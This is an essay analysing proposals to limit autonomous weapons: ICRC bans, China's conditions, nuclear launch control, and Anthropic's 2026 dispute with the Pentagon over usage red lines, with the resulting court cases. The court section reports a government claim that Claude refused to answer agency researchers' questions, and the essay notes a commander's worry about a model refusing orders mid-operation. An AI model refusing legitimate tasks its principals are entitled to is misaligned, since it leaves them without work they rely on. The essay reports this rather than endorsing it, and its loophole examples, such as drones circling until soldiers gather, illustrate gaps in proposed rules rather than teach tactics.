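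A drone that recognises an army truck and destroys it will probably kill any soldiers in the cab, but its target is the truck, so the ban presumably allows the attack. Otherwise the ban would also forbid attacks on tanks and warships, which the ICRC would permit. The case is less clear if the drone checks for body heat in the cab to tell a working truck from a wreck. The army using the drone could say that the heat only helps to identify the truck, but the drone would then attack only trucks with people in them.

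A soldier standing beside a tank is in a similar position. The blast kills him, but the drone's target was the tank, and the law of war already allowed the enemy to attack him. An army could exploit this by programming the drone to circle until several soldiers have gathered around the tank. States could close both gaps by agreeing that the presence of people may never count in favour of a strike. Their presence would still have to be allowed to count against a strike, since a drone may need to recognise people to avoid civilians.

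The ban on autonomous weapons that target people gives a surrendering tank crew some protection. Once the crew climbs out with their hands up, nobody may lawfully attack them. A drone that targets people could easily miss the gesture, and the crew would still be potential targets however far they moved from the tank. A drone that targets only tanks will ignore them once they are far enough away, but it may kill them if they are still next to the tank. A rule about targets won't prevent this, but a person watching might, which is one reason the ICRC also asks for supervision.

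The enemy can see that a drone has killed a soldier in an open field, but usually can't tell whether a pilot chose him, and pilots in Ukraine routinely hunt individual soldiers. Finding software that recognises people in a wrecked drone proves little, because the army can say it was there to spare them. Two armies that wanted to show good faith could fit only armour-piercing warheads, which are poorly suited to killing scattered infantry, to drones without a radio link. The wrecks would then count as evidence, but the drones would be less effective against lightly built targets such as radars.

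A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be hardest on an army whose enemy moves on foot in twos and threes. Drones that could find those soldiers by themselves would be very useful under heavy jamming. Paul Scharre argues in *Army of None* (2018) that armies need autonomy less against people than against machines, because people don't move at machine speed. His argument addresses the need for speed, but it is less persuasive for an army that needs autonomy because it has lost its radio links or run out of pilots.

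Some people object that the ban could lead to more deaths. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) summarises their argument that machines don't panic or seek revenge, and can wait before returning fire because they have no instinct to save themselves, so they might one day tell civilians from soldiers better than frightened people do. But an army could get much of this benefit if a person selected each target and the software could only stop the attack.

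### Objects that are military by nature

In 2021 the ICRC proposed limits on all other autonomous weapons, including "constraining them to objects that are military objectives by nature". The law of war also lets armies attack objects because of how the enemy uses or intends to use them, such as a school occupied by troops. Under the ICRC's limit, only people could choose such targets, because recognising them takes a judgment about context that can't be made by matching objects to a stored profile.

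This limit nearly includes the ban on targeting people, because a person is not an object. An army that followed it strictly could use an autonomous weapon against a tank but not against a soldier beside it. The limit gives a surrendering tank crew no further protection, because their tank is still military by nature after they surrender.

Lorries are the difficult case. A lorry built for the army probably qualifies, while a van that soldiers have borrowed does not, even when it is full of shells. A commercial lorry that the army bought and painted green falls somewhere in between, and the same model may be delivering food nearby. States could settle such cases by publishing a list of vehicle, radar and ship models, and the enemy could check a burnt-out vehicle against it. An army that wanted to add a type of lorry would have to announce it, which is much harder than loosening a software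 setting. As with attacks on people, the enemy would often not know whether a pilot or the weapon chose the lorry.

One objection is that armies would respond by moving more of their supplies in vans, which would help them evade drones that hunt on their own but put real civilian vans in more danger from other attacks. The ICRC can reply that the limit leaves pilots free to attack a van they have identified as military. The incentive to use vans is therefore strongest far behind the front, where pilots have no link to their drones, and this is also where the limit would most hamper an army's attacks. Russia and Ukraine both rely on civilian vehicles, so they would probably find a ban on autonomous attacks on people easier to accept than a limit that stopped their long-range drones from attacking each other's supply vans, though neither would be easy.

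### Unpredictable weapons

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". It is particularly concerned about machine learning that lets a weapon's behaviour change after activation. Defense One (2021) reported that Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, said such weapons should be ruled out, notably because their effects are indiscriminate.

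The word "sufficiently" makes this ban a matter of degree. Critics can add that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable in one sense, since by the ICRC's own definition the user doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC would presumably reply that not knowing *which* radar a drone will hit is different from not knowing whether it will hit only radars. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle how reliably the drone must keep to radars.

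States could try to set a numerical limit on how often an autonomous weapon picks a wrong target. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone does so in fewer than one attack in 100, an army needs about 300 tests in a row without a mistake. For one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. But the army would run these tests itself, on its own range and with decoys of its own choosing, so the enemy could not check the results. The results would also go out of date when the enemy changed its camouflage.

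A narrower rule that forbade a weapon's software to change between launch and impact would be clearer, because any change would break it. An army's own inspectors could check compliance by comparing copies of the software from before and after a flight, whenever they recovered the drone. Commanders would accept the rule easily, since few of them want a drone that learns new targets while flying over their own troops. For the same reason, the rule would prevent very little. It would also allow an army to retrain the software every night and launch drones with the new version the next morning.

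### China's five conditions

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. Unacceptable weapons have five basic characteristics:

1. They carry enough of a payload to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
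3. Once the weapon has started, there is "no way to terminate the operation".
4. The weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what people expected.

The proposed prohibition covers weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* interprets the list the same way, so a weapon that lacks even one of them may have any degree of autonomy, provided that human involvement is "appropriate". Lawfare points out that China had already defined autonomous weapons about as narrowly in April 2018, a few days before its delegation called for a ban.

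Because of the fifth condition, that the weapon learns, even an antipersonnel landmine does not count as unacceptable. A landmine is lethal, nobody controls it once it is in the ground, an ordinary one has no off switch, and it will kill a child as readily as a soldier, but it doesn't learn. The drone that searches for radars without a radio link doesn't count as unacceptable either, since it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. An army could also keep a borderline weapon from counting as unacceptable by adding an off switch.

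According to China's paper, acceptable weapons are "always under human control" and people can suspend them at any time. The radar drone fails this test too, so it is neither unacceptable nor acceptable. The paper leaves each country to decide on its own measures.

The prohibition is a fairly clear line, at least if states can agree on what counts as learning beyond expectations. It is also very easy to accept, because no sane commander wants a weapon that he can't stop and that attacks regardless of the target, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. China can answer that states banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, a precedent its paper cites. It can also answer that a narrow ban could grow, and it did encourage more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. But an army might have wanted blinding lasers. If nobody wants to build a weapon, its absence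 from the battlefield doesn't show that the ban is working.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022.

"Human control" is easier to apply to nuclear weapons than to drones, because it covers a single decision, whether to launch. With drones, an army can enlarge the search area or, if it is short of operators, have one person supervise many aircraft at once. Neither problem arises with a president's decision to launch. Armies make thousands of decisions about conventional targets in a month, so saving a little time on each is valuable, and each gives them a chance to loosen the rules slightly. By contrast, no government has used a nuclear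 weapon in war since 1945. A government that wanted to automate the launch decision would have to design a system for it, and the people involved would know they were giving that decision to software.

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to cross between continents, and one from a submarine may take much less, so a president under attack could have only minutes to decide. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might see a case for an automatic reply. But most leaders have a strong reason to keep the decision for themselves, whatever their enemies do, and this probably protects the limit better than its wording does.

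An enemy can't see whether the limit is being kept, because a nuclear explosion doesn't reveal who or what ordered it. Human control could also become nominal if software interprets the warning signals and the president only confirms its conclusion. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The Lima statement doesn't specify how much a person in his position should know.

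The commitment is political, with no inspections, and the two governments do not appear to have turned it into a treaty. Biden left office two months later. Russia, which has more warheads than any other country, was not part of it. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would put a version of the American side of the commitment into law. A future Congress could repeal that law, but it would have to do so openly.

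### Why the landmine ban is hard to copy

In *Army of None*, Scharre compares four options for states: banning fully autonomous weapons, banning only the ones that target people, agreeing on "rules of the road" to make accidents and escalation less likely, and adopting a general principle that war requires human judgment.

Scharre was sceptical of a complete ban, since the weapons may be too useful and cheating too easy. A ban on targeting people looked more feasible to him because armies would give up less. Rules of the road, such as rules on how uncrewed ships behave near an adversary's ships, would require militaries to give up still less, and might suit rivals that mainly want to avoid an accidental war. A general principle could stay relevant as technology changes, but it would again be a graded standard. When the ICRC published its position in 2021, Scharre called it nuanced and told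 Defense One that many states were likely to take their cues from it.

Sauer thinks that the search for a category of weapon to ban was a mistake from the start. Arms control used to begin by defining a piece of hardware. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how to count nuclear weapons, and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe counted military equipment. But autonomy is a function that almost any weapon could have. It is mostly software, which an army can copy at nearly no cost, and nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on people. A weapon's parts may not all be in the same place. Sauer therefore wants states to accept a positive obligation to keep human control, rather than a prohibition on a class of weapons.

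The 1997 landmine treaty, like a ban on autonomous weapons, defines what it prohibits by how the weapon works, since it distinguishes mines set off by their victims from those set off by a soldier. The important difference is that a mine's pressure plate is a physical part, which an inspector can find and an engineer has to remove. A drone can switch from attacking only what its pilot marks to attacking whatever it recognises when somebody loads a new file.

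Sauer's argument is strongest against a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" as such. It is weaker against a ban on autonomous attacks on people, which applies to an act rather than a kind of drone. He more or less accepts this when he writes that the crux is which targets a weapon attacks. In his examples, a frigate's defences can fire at incoming missiles on their own for brief periods at sea and still be under human control, while a tank gun in a city would need a person to trigger every shell. He also concludes that no single standard fits every case, which makes the question one of degree again.

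He adds a second reason for doubt, which no wording can remove. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon, and armies could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions. Autonomy could give armies faster reactions, lower staffing needs and drones that still work under jamming, in most of what they do. A state that gives all this up loses far more than one that scraps its cluster munitions. This favours narrow bans, which leave most of these advantages in place.

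### A company's red line

Early in 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, tried to hold its own government to a limit of this kind. It was one of four companies that had won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, according to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

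Its chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to power such weapons, and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation and had offered to help make the systems more reliable. He also thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. The ban was therefore provisional, and better software and oversight would remove much of the case for it.

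The Pentagon held that Anthropic must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, AP reported. It also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either of the excluded purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having a say. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, makes the practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the armed forces can't plan around a critical tool if its maker keeps control over lawful uses of it. A commander would reasonably worry about a model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation.

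The two sides used different definitions. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". The Pentagon's directive also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, so a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, with a sailor at the console, is autonomous for the Pentagon but apparently not fully autonomous for Anthropic. The radar drone meets both definitions. Just Security notes that the term has no settled meaning and that the dispute drew on competing definitions. On its reading, the directive does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has never said so directly.

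The parties disagree about how much Anthropic refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Amodei had listed only the two exceptions and said the Pentagon already used Claude for operational planning.

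On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. The label is meant to keep suppliers from endangering military systems, and Amodei said the government had never before applied it to an American company. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026), he offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition because the United States was engaged in major combat operations. The armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites.

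### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract's wording is weaker, since it allows use for all lawful purposes and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

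The restriction therefore forbids only what the Pentagon's own rules forbid. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the clause already forbids very little.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, think this is wrong, at least on the wording OpenAI has published. American courts normally take "lawful" to mean lawful when somebody acts, not when the parties signed. In one of their examples, a railway gave a couple free passes for life in 1871. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court ruled that the couple could no longer enforce the deal. Parties can add a clause preserving the old rules, but the published text has none, and a court might not enforce one against the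 government. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, agreed that the language adds little to "all lawful use".

OpenAI also sets a technical limit by providing its models only through the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which is right for a drone cut off by jamming. The limit is nearly all-or-nothing, and OpenAI can tell whether it has handed over a copy of its model. But it doesn't cover a weapon with a working connection, which could in principle take its targets from a model in a data centre. For those cases OpenAI relies on its own safety software and on staff who work alongside the Pentagon.

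### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on one of those laws, finding that the government had punished it for speaking publicly. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

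The appeals court in Washington was more cautious. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, weighing one company's financial losses against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September, finding "ample support" for it.

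The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law required a bad motive, and that the appeals court did not suggest Anthropic had one. The majority thought the second law required only a risk that Claude would fail the armed forces when they needed it. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malice too.

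Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

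### What a supplier can hold

Anthropic kept its red line under considerable pressure, but there is no sign that the armed forces gave up any weapon because of it. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had arranged to use models from eight other technology companies on its classified systems. A supplier's refusal restrains an army only if every capable supplier refuses. If eight such suppliers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all eight would refuse would be about 17 per cent. In practice it is probably lower, since each refusal makes the contract more valuable to whoever accepts it.

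The appeals court's reasoning creates another difficulty for companies that want to enforce such limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. But a company needs some influence of this kind to enforce its red line. OpenAI has it too, through the safety software it runs and updates, and the Pentagon has accepted that arrangement so far. If the ruling stands, the government may be able to treat a supplier as a security risk because it can enforce its limits.

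The episode is weak evidence about whether clear limits outlast vague ones in war. Claude's terms of use were not a bargain with Iran, which offered nothing in return and could not have seen whether anyone kept them. Both sides could have defined the line better, but it failed because the Pentagon rejected a limit that somebody else would interpret, not because it was vague. The Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI that refers back to the Pentagon's own policies. Governments may likewise prefer treaty wording that lets them judge their own compliance.

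## The case for keeping a graded standard

Vague wording can be good law, even though governments have an obvious interest in wording that lets them judge themselves. Most countries require drivers to stop at red lights and also to take reasonable care. Few people think the requirement of reasonable care is worthless because care comes in degrees.

### Deciding the details later

Legal theorists call the red light a rule and reasonable care a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard required afterwards. A rule therefore usually takes more effort to write, and a standard takes more effort to use, because everyone who has to follow it must work out what it means in their case.

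Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed rule on drone searches takes 5,000 more days of work to write than the standard "appropriate judgment", and that applying the standard takes an officer a tenth of a day longer per mission than applying the rule. The time the rule saves makes up for the extra drafting time after 50,000 missions. An army that flies 1,000 of these missions a day reaches that number in 50 days. For a new type of weapon that flies 200 missions a year, it would take 250 years. A standard therefore suits rare cases, and also unforeseen ones, for which nobody could have written a rule.

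Autonomous weapons change quickly, which makes a serious argument for a standard that can cover systems its drafters did not foresee. Diplomats writing a rule in 2013 might have required a person to press a button before each attack. That rule would not have addressed the AI agents that worry Davidovic, which select the evidence a person sees before pressing the button. A requirement for "meaningful" control arguably covers them. The Hague declaration of 1899 had a similar gap, since it covered gas projectiles but not the cylinders from which Germany released its gas.

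However, the drafters of 1899 did not need a standard to close that gap. They could have banned gas no matter how an army delivered it, which would have been a broader and simpler rule. Kaplow himself distinguishes how simple a law is from when its content is decided.

A bigger difficulty is that Kaplow's standards rely on somebody to judge the act afterwards and decide what the standard required. Two armies at war have no court to tell them what "appropriate" means in time to be useful. Each decides for itself, knows far more about its own weapons than the enemy does, and can pick the answer it prefers. Drone attacks on vehicles are also now so common that it makes more sense to have a rule for them and a standard for everything else.

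### Agreement first, content later

Crootof makes a more political argument for imprecision. States find it easier to agree on an attractive principle than on its details. In 1948 they declared that everyone has a right to life, though they disagreed about abortion and the death penalty. She thinks "meaningful human control" could work the same way. It would forbid the most extreme weapons at once, and states would work out the details as they reviewed new ones. Philosophers, engineers and campaigners could all join the discussion, because the phrase is not technical.

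The UN talks support the first half of this argument. According to The Express Tribune, 128 countries agreed to the September text, and a text that set a maximum search time would almost certainly have failed.

State practice can make the standard more specific only if states disclose what they do. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate suggested in September that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons, and India wanted a forum for discussing how states carry out the agreed text at home. If a dozen armies reported that they never let a drone search for more than an hour, others might come to see an hour as the expected limit. An army that allowed six hours would then be expected to explain why, even though nobody had negotiated a limit.

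But practice can also give a vague phrase a weak meaning. According to Bode and Watts, decades of air defence have led armed forces to accept a few seconds to veto a shot as enough human control. A state can also accept a text while denying that it adds anything. Turkey's delegate said that "must" in the September text refers only to obligations each state already has, according to another United Nations transcript. Austria's delegate warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

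One of Crootof's own examples, antipersonnel landmines, is discouraging. The law of war forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and campaigners argued that this rule already covered the mines. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a while, are lawful. The vague rule could not settle the dispute, so states that wanted to be rid of mines wrote a treaty banning all antipersonnel mines, including smart ones. Imprecision let states agree on a principle, but it took a bright line to remove the mines, and only from the armies of states that joined the treaty.

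### Proportionality in a long war

Much of the law of war already depends on judgments of degree. Proportionality requires one, and even distinction leaves open how sure an attacker must be that someone is not a civilian. Hardly anybody wants to repeal these principles because they are vague. They clearly rule out flattening a block of flats full of civilians to kill one sniper, and they give military lawyers grounds to object to less extreme attacks.

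An officer may also respect proportionality because he fears a court martial, whatever the enemy does. This is probably the best reply to the sceptic's first premise.

The evidence from long wars is thin and not very encouraging. Morrow ranked compliance on eight issues, and treatment of civilians came last. He also found that armies comply less when they are losing. But his ranking does not measure proportionality separately, and states wrote that rule into a general treaty only in 1977, after most of the wars he studied. In Gaza, the Israeli military said it followed the law throughout, although it had loosened its limits on civilian deaths within hours of the Hamas attack. Even if it did follow the law, the same standard allowed two very different practices.

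Some of the restraint that people credit to proportionality may have come from officers choosing not to order lawful attacks. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, point out that the law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them. Suppose military lawyers would clear 1,000 strikes, and officers order only 700 of them, out of mercy, doubt or lack of interest. A weapon that attacks everything it lawfully can would carry out all 1,000, 43 per cent more, without anyone breaking the law. To keep the same restraint, states might need to hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than people.

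### What commanders want

Commanders dislike weapons that do things no one intended. If human control prevents that, an army has a reason to keep it whatever the enemy does. Legro's history of submarines, bombing and gas gives some support for this, since armed forces mostly kept the limits that suited the way they wanted to fight.

The US directive relies on the same interest. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, notes that the 2023 version refers six times to "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as intended, while the 2012 version never does. He suspects the Pentagon mainly wanted to help designers get weapons through review, because they can now tick off the requirements one by one. But an army may want its weapons quickly and also want them to work.

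A commander has less reason to keep human control when doing so means losing more hits. In another invented example, 100 drones hit 60 correct targets and one wrong one when the radio link works and a person approves every target. When the drones choose for themselves, they hit 65 correct targets and six wrong ones. Autonomy adds five hits and five mistakes, so a commander will keep control if he minds a mistake more than he values a hit. Under heavy jamming, the drones that need approval hit only 25 correct targets and still one wrong one, while the autonomous ones do as well as before. Autonomy now adds 40 hits and the same five mistakes, so the commander will keep control only if he thinks one mistake is at least as bad as losing eight hits.

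If the mistakes are likely to hit his own tanks, he may well think so, as the US Air Force did after Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft. His self-interest gives much less protection to civilians whose vans might be hit by mistake.

Human control can be an even greater disadvantage when operations are fast. Crootof discusses cyber operations, in which automated defences act faster than people can. Requiring a person to approve each action there would be "a dangerous impediment" to both defence and attack, and once one side automates its defences, the other may have to automate its attacks. A commander may then want to keep human control but be unable to do so without losing.

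In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an expert group, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack quickly. Crootof, following Horowitz and Scharre, objects that since the catapult was invented, people have attacked targets they could not fully see with weapons they could not call back. She adds that a guided munition often endangers fewer people on both sides than a bomber with a pilot. A defender can answer that this is why the standard should be graded. A graded standard can allow for these cases, but it then requires the least control where armies most want to give control up.

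### Judgment before launch

Israel's delegate argued to the UN group that people can exercise judgment before launch, and Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* develops that view in detail. Designers choose the data used to train software to recognise targets, and the screen on which an operator sees them. Commanders set the area, the duration and the types of target, and they train their units with the weapon. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it, but they get tired and overloaded, and in some ways they have less control than anyone else involved.

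There is a good argument against relying on a person's final approval of each target. Suppose an army tests its software on muddy, damaged and camouflaged tanks, and its commander sends the drones only into a valley with no civilians. That army may well have more control over its attacks than one whose reviewers approve a target every six seconds.

The article acknowledges that testing cannot predict everything, particularly against an enemy who adapts, and that people may assume they have control when they don't. It therefore calls for states to specify who makes each judgment, and when. States have found this difficult. According to the United Nations transcript, the American and French delegates told the September meeting that the expert group had not settled how to review modified weapons, and France also listed testing among the gaps. An army that retrains its drones every week could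 cite a careful review even though the review covered software it no longer uses.

If programming alone counts as control, it is also hard to name a weapon that fails the standard. Crootof imagines a state that takes this view, and she cites a report that an American delegate implied something similar in 2014. By that reasoning, people control even a landmine, because someone designed it. The standard would need a minimum for each stage, such as testing against the enemy's current camouflage, so that careful design could not make up for carelessness at launch.

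Shany and Shereshevsky think planning can't replace a choice made at the moment of attack. They retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which a half-dressed enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed Orwell to shoot him, but he didn't, partly because of the trousers, which no engineer would have listed in advance as a reason to hold fire.

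Shany and Shereshevsky concede that machines might spare enough lives to outweigh the value of leaving soldiers a last-minute choice to show mercy, and that weapons might be programmed to show restraint. Soldiers also kill out of anger, so leaving them that choice does not always help. An artillery crew firing at a map reference has no more chance than a drone to notice something about a man that might lead them to spare him. The argument from mercy is therefore strongest for attacks on individual people at close range, and fairly weak for a drone that attacks radars.

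Spreading judgment over many people also makes it harder to punish anyone. Crootof points out that if an informed operator launched a well-tested weapon and it did something terrible, without anyone having acted wilfully, international criminal law would hold nobody responsible. If a hundred engineers and officers each contributed a little of the judgment, each can say that his own part was reasonable. This matters for a standard that armies must enforce on themselves, because officers take it seriously partly out of fear of punishment.

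### Bending and breaking

A state under pressure can either keep a bright line or renounce it. Five of Russia's neighbours renounced the landmine ban in 2025. ThePrint's report on the autonomous weapons talks lists European withdrawals as part of the difficult background.

Suppose a treaty required a person to choose every target, and a country facing invasion decided that jamming had made two-hour autonomous searches necessary. It would have to leave the treaty, which would then no longer stop it from allowing day-long searches. Under a graded standard, it could claim that two hours was appropriate, but its officers would still have to argue for a third hour. The standard would also still exist after the war, when other states could press for a stricter reading.

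The objection to a graded standard is that it may survive only on paper, as the American law on air defence did while Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode. By contrast, a state that leaves a treaty at least lets its neighbours know that something has changed.

A bright-line rule can also allow suspension. Ukraine declared a suspension of the landmine treaty, although that treaty does not provide for one. A treaty on autonomous weapons could permit suspension on condition that the state announces it, names the weapons concerned and renews it every six months. The state could then suspend the rule openly without leaving the treaty. The risk is that every state at war would suspend the rule on the first day.

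### A few bans and a general duty

Many of those who want a treaty, including the ICRC, would combine bright lines with a graded standard. Stop Killer Robots would ban any autonomous weapon that people cannot meaningfully control, Anews reports, so its ban would itself rely on a graded standard. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement that Anews quotes. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), so being at war does not necessarily lead a government to oppose one.

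France says that the UN group's September text already has this two-part structure, but the prohibitions in earlier drafts were not very demanding. A November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft, the sentence on control states only that it is needed, and the prohibitions largely repeat existing law. One forbids attacking civilians with these weapons, which is illegal with any weapon. Another provision directs states not to acquire weapons that nobody can use lawfully, but lets them keep the "minimum quantity necessary" for training and countermeasures, which is a matter of degree.

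Reaching Critical Will reports that the chair moved the control requirement from the part of the text on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. That suggests he thought the requirement added something to existing law.

Stricter bans would set a fixed limit on how far the general duty could be loosened, but only for the aspect of control they cover. If a treaty had limited drones to targets that are military by nature, the army that loosened its drone's rules over 27 months would probably have had to stop widening the target class after month 18, when its drones were hunting armoured vehicles, because many trucks that tow guns are ordinary trucks. The treaty would not have stopped the army from expanding the search area from 64 to 400 square kilometres, lengthening the search from two hours to six, or having each operator watch 30 drones instead of ten. Area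 multiplied by time would still have risen almost nineteenfold, but the ban would have made that growth less dangerous because few civilian vehicles look like tanks.

States could also cap the window, for example by forbidding any search longer than twelve hours without a new human decision. The graded duty would normally require a much shorter search, but people come to treat a maximum as the normal amount, as many drivers do with a speed limit. A lawyer defending an eleven-hour search could argue that states had considered the matter and chosen twelve. China's narrow ban carries a more extreme version of this risk, because a manufacturer could present anything outside it as acceptable.

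Bans also take up time that negotiators could spend on the duty. The chair told the September meeting that the UN group had 30 days of formal meetings in three years. On the last of those days, he was still explaining what counts as a "specific group of targets". That work was necessary because a treaty has to define the weapons it covers. But states will fight harder over a definition when more depends on it, which will leave them less time to discuss how long a drone may search.

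A treaty could discourage the idea that everything it does not ban is acceptable by requiring states to justify the window and the level of supervision for each weapon they field, even weapons far from anything banned. The bans and this duty could be in separate documents. Switzerland told the September meeting that it was open to combining legally and politically binding elements. If the bans were in a binding protocol and the duty in a political commitment, a state that renounced the bans in an emergency would still have promised to keep its other autonomous weapons under human control. However, that promise would be even easier to reinterpret than a treaty.
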